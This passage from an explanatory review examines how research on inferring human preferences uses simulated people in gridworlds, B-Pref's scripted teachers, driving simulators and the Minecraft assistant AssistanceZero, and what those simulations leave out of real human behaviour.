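Wichers and three colleagues continued this work at the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They repeated the test in the apple-and-fence grid, again with 50 training examples, and a classifier built on the agent's network again did better than one that learned from the image alone. Then they tried VizDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom for training agents. A monster stood in for the human, and the classifier had to predict whether the monster was attacking the agent or another character. Building on the agent's network worked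 no better than learning from the game's images, and the team stopped.

A reader suggested that the agent's network won't help if a preference is too easy or too hard to learn. If the preference is obvious from the image, the network isn't needed, and if it is too subtle, the agent won't have learned it either. One of the team agreed, and said the preference was too easy in some environments, including the gridworld. But this doesn't fit the results, because the gridworld is where the agent's network did help. In Doom, the image may have shown plainly whom the monster was attacking, or the agent may never have needed to know.

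The explanation fits either result unless someone measures the difficulty separately. One way to do this would be to vary the number of labelled examples. A preference is too easy for this test if a classifier trained on images is nearly perfect after 50 examples, and probably too hard if no classifier beats guessing after several thousand. The team chose its preferences mostly by intuition.

### What a small grid leaves out

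The same researcher usually writes both the simulated person and the algorithm's model of that person, so both can leave out the same thing. Both often leave out the fact that people learn as they go. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) simulated demonstrators who were still learning their way around a gridworld. An algorithm that assumed their habits were settled gave the true reward function a probability of just over 4%. The paper cites this as a reason to let people practise before recording them, as Knox and colleagues did with their delivery task.

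Small grids also don't show how hard planning can be. A real person would take in all ten cells of the lunch grid at a glance and walk around the wall, so the simulated person is short-sighted only because the researcher made it so. In tasks this easy, different ways of deciding may look alike. *Effects of Decision Complexity in Goal-seeking Gridworlds* (Nguyen and Gonzalez, 2020) compared reinforcement learning agents with a model of how people decide from remembered experiences. Their accuracy was similar in simple grids. As the decisions became more complex, the reinforcement learning agents tended to settle for targets that were easier to reach but had lower rewards, while the memory model kept pursuing the valuable ones. The study compared programs with each other, so it doesn't show which of them people resemble.

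Demonstrations also leave many cells unvisited. In econirl's *Gridworld navigation*, a test from a software package for estimating rewards, 500 simulated walkers start in one corner of an 8-by-8 grid and head for the opposite one. Adding walkers provides more evidence about the usual routes but little about the cells away from them. Freire and colleagues reduce the problem to two left-or-right choices that lead to four endpoints. The expert always turns right at the start because the best endpoint is on that side. The learner then starts on the left branch, where the demonstrations provide no information about which endpoint is better. Asking someone to compare the two endpoints would provide that information.

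Replacing the simulated walker with a human player solves some of these problems but brings back the question of what the player wants. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) uses data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through gridworlds with coloured tiles and earned two cents for each point. At that rate, the meal in the lunch test would be worth only eight cents more than the snack, after the cost of the moves. A player who just wants to finish would take the snack in both layouts, as would someone who doesn't care for the meal. Moving the wall would not distinguish these two players, though raising the payment might.

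Some of those participants also knew that another person would watch their route and try to learn from it. This gave them a reason to choose a route that showed what the tiles were worth, even if it earned less. An algorithm that treated such a route as an ordinary attempt to earn points could misread it.

### B-Pref: flawed teachers in larger tasks

*B-Pref* (2021) also gives simulated people one flaw at a time, but in larger tasks. These people, called teachers, compare short segments of behaviour while an algorithm learns to make a two-legged or four-legged figure walk, or a robot arm press a button or sweep an object into place. The teachers are simulated because waiting for real people would make comparing many algorithms too slow.

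One teacher always prefers the segment with the higher partial return. The others each differ from this one in a single way:

- The stochastic teacher follows the Boltzmann formula.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer when the segments contain too little reward.
- The equal teacher calls segments with similar returns equally good.
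- The myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of each segment.

The myopic teacher neglects what happened earlier, whereas short-sightedness in the lunch test means neglecting what will happen later. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that the stochastic and mistaken teachers also differ more than they might seem to. At β = 1, a stochastic teacher picks the worse of two segments 45% of the time when their returns differ by 0.2, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. A mistaken teacher with a 10% error rate is wrong 10% of the time in both cases, so it sometimes gives answers that no reward function can explain.

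Both algorithms tested in *B-Pref* did fairly well with teachers who never gave a wrong answer, but often did badly with stochastic teachers and those who made mistakes. On the four-legged task, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the one who always picked a winner.

These tasks are too complex for exact planning, so a poor score may only mean that training failed. *B-Pref* partly allows for this by comparing each walking score with the score reinforcement learning reaches using the true rewards. However, it doesn't test the learned rewards in environments that work differently, which is where the lunch test exposes the error. All its teachers also judge by some version of partial return, although Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better. An algorithm could therefore learn well from every teacher in *B-Pref* and still infer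 the wrong rewards from people who judge the quality of decisions.

Researchers still use these scripted teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to answer yes-or-no questions about single segments. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly checks simulated feedback by training the same method on scripted and human judgements. The average score across seven datasets was 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with people. The largest drop was on a walking task, from 108.1 to 90.8. Scripted teachers were therefore a reasonable guide to results with people on average, but not for every task.

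### What survives outside the grid

Some findings from gridworlds have held up in richer settings. Chan and colleagues' result about informative biases also appeared in a driving simulator, where they could no longer plan or infer exactly. A guess among the four possible reward functions would be right 25% of the time. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead left the typical probability assigned to the true reward function at 25%, while watching one who planned three steps ahead raised it to about 50%. The short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them and otherwise merged normally, whereas the far-sighted driver merged in every case.

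Kim and colleagues' feasible-set method, which limits how far each demonstrator can fall short, kept its advantage when they moved from the portal grid to a language model using arithmetic tools. As in the grid, adding demonstrators helped, raising the share of correct answers ranked above nearly correct ones from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method did worse than giving every answer the same score. However, the researchers had to replace the grid's exact measure of regret with these rankings, and the demonstrators were still programs with flaws the researchers had chosen.

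With real people, researchers usually don't know the true reward. In the study of foresight on the road, a different group, also Kim and colleagues, first tested their method on simulated pedestrians. It ranked them by how much their foresight changed near a vehicle, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true order. The method also improved predictions for human participants, but there was no record of how far ahead they had really looked. The researchers suggest putting participants under time pressure, which would come close to installing a bias in a real person, and checking whether the inferred foresight shrinks.

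Researchers can keep the reward known in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) showed players a blueprint of a house and trained an assistant to work out the design by watching them. The task has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier work on such assistants had mostly used small gridworlds with about ten or fewer.

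The basic idea still worked at this larger scale, but it needed a new algorithm. With a simulated player, an assistant trained by standard reinforcement learning built at most 7% of the house, even after the researchers adjusted it to help more. An assistant using their new algorithm, which predicts the design and the player's next moves separately and then plans ahead, built 27%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

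Laidlaw and colleagues also compared models of the player. The prediction error in the table is the average of −ln(p) over real players' actions when they built alone, where p is the probability the model gave to each action.

| Model of the player | Prediction error | House completed after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with some randomness, similar to Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser that searches ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
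| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly, although they had the correct goal. Imitation predicted individual actions best but fell behind over a whole game, probably because small errors accumulated. Combining imitation with planning came closest to people's pace and predicted their actions almost as well as imitation alone, so the researchers used the combined model to train their final assistant. This model doesn't identify which of the players' habits are mistakes. The assistant could help without that information because the blueprint already defined the goal the players were given.
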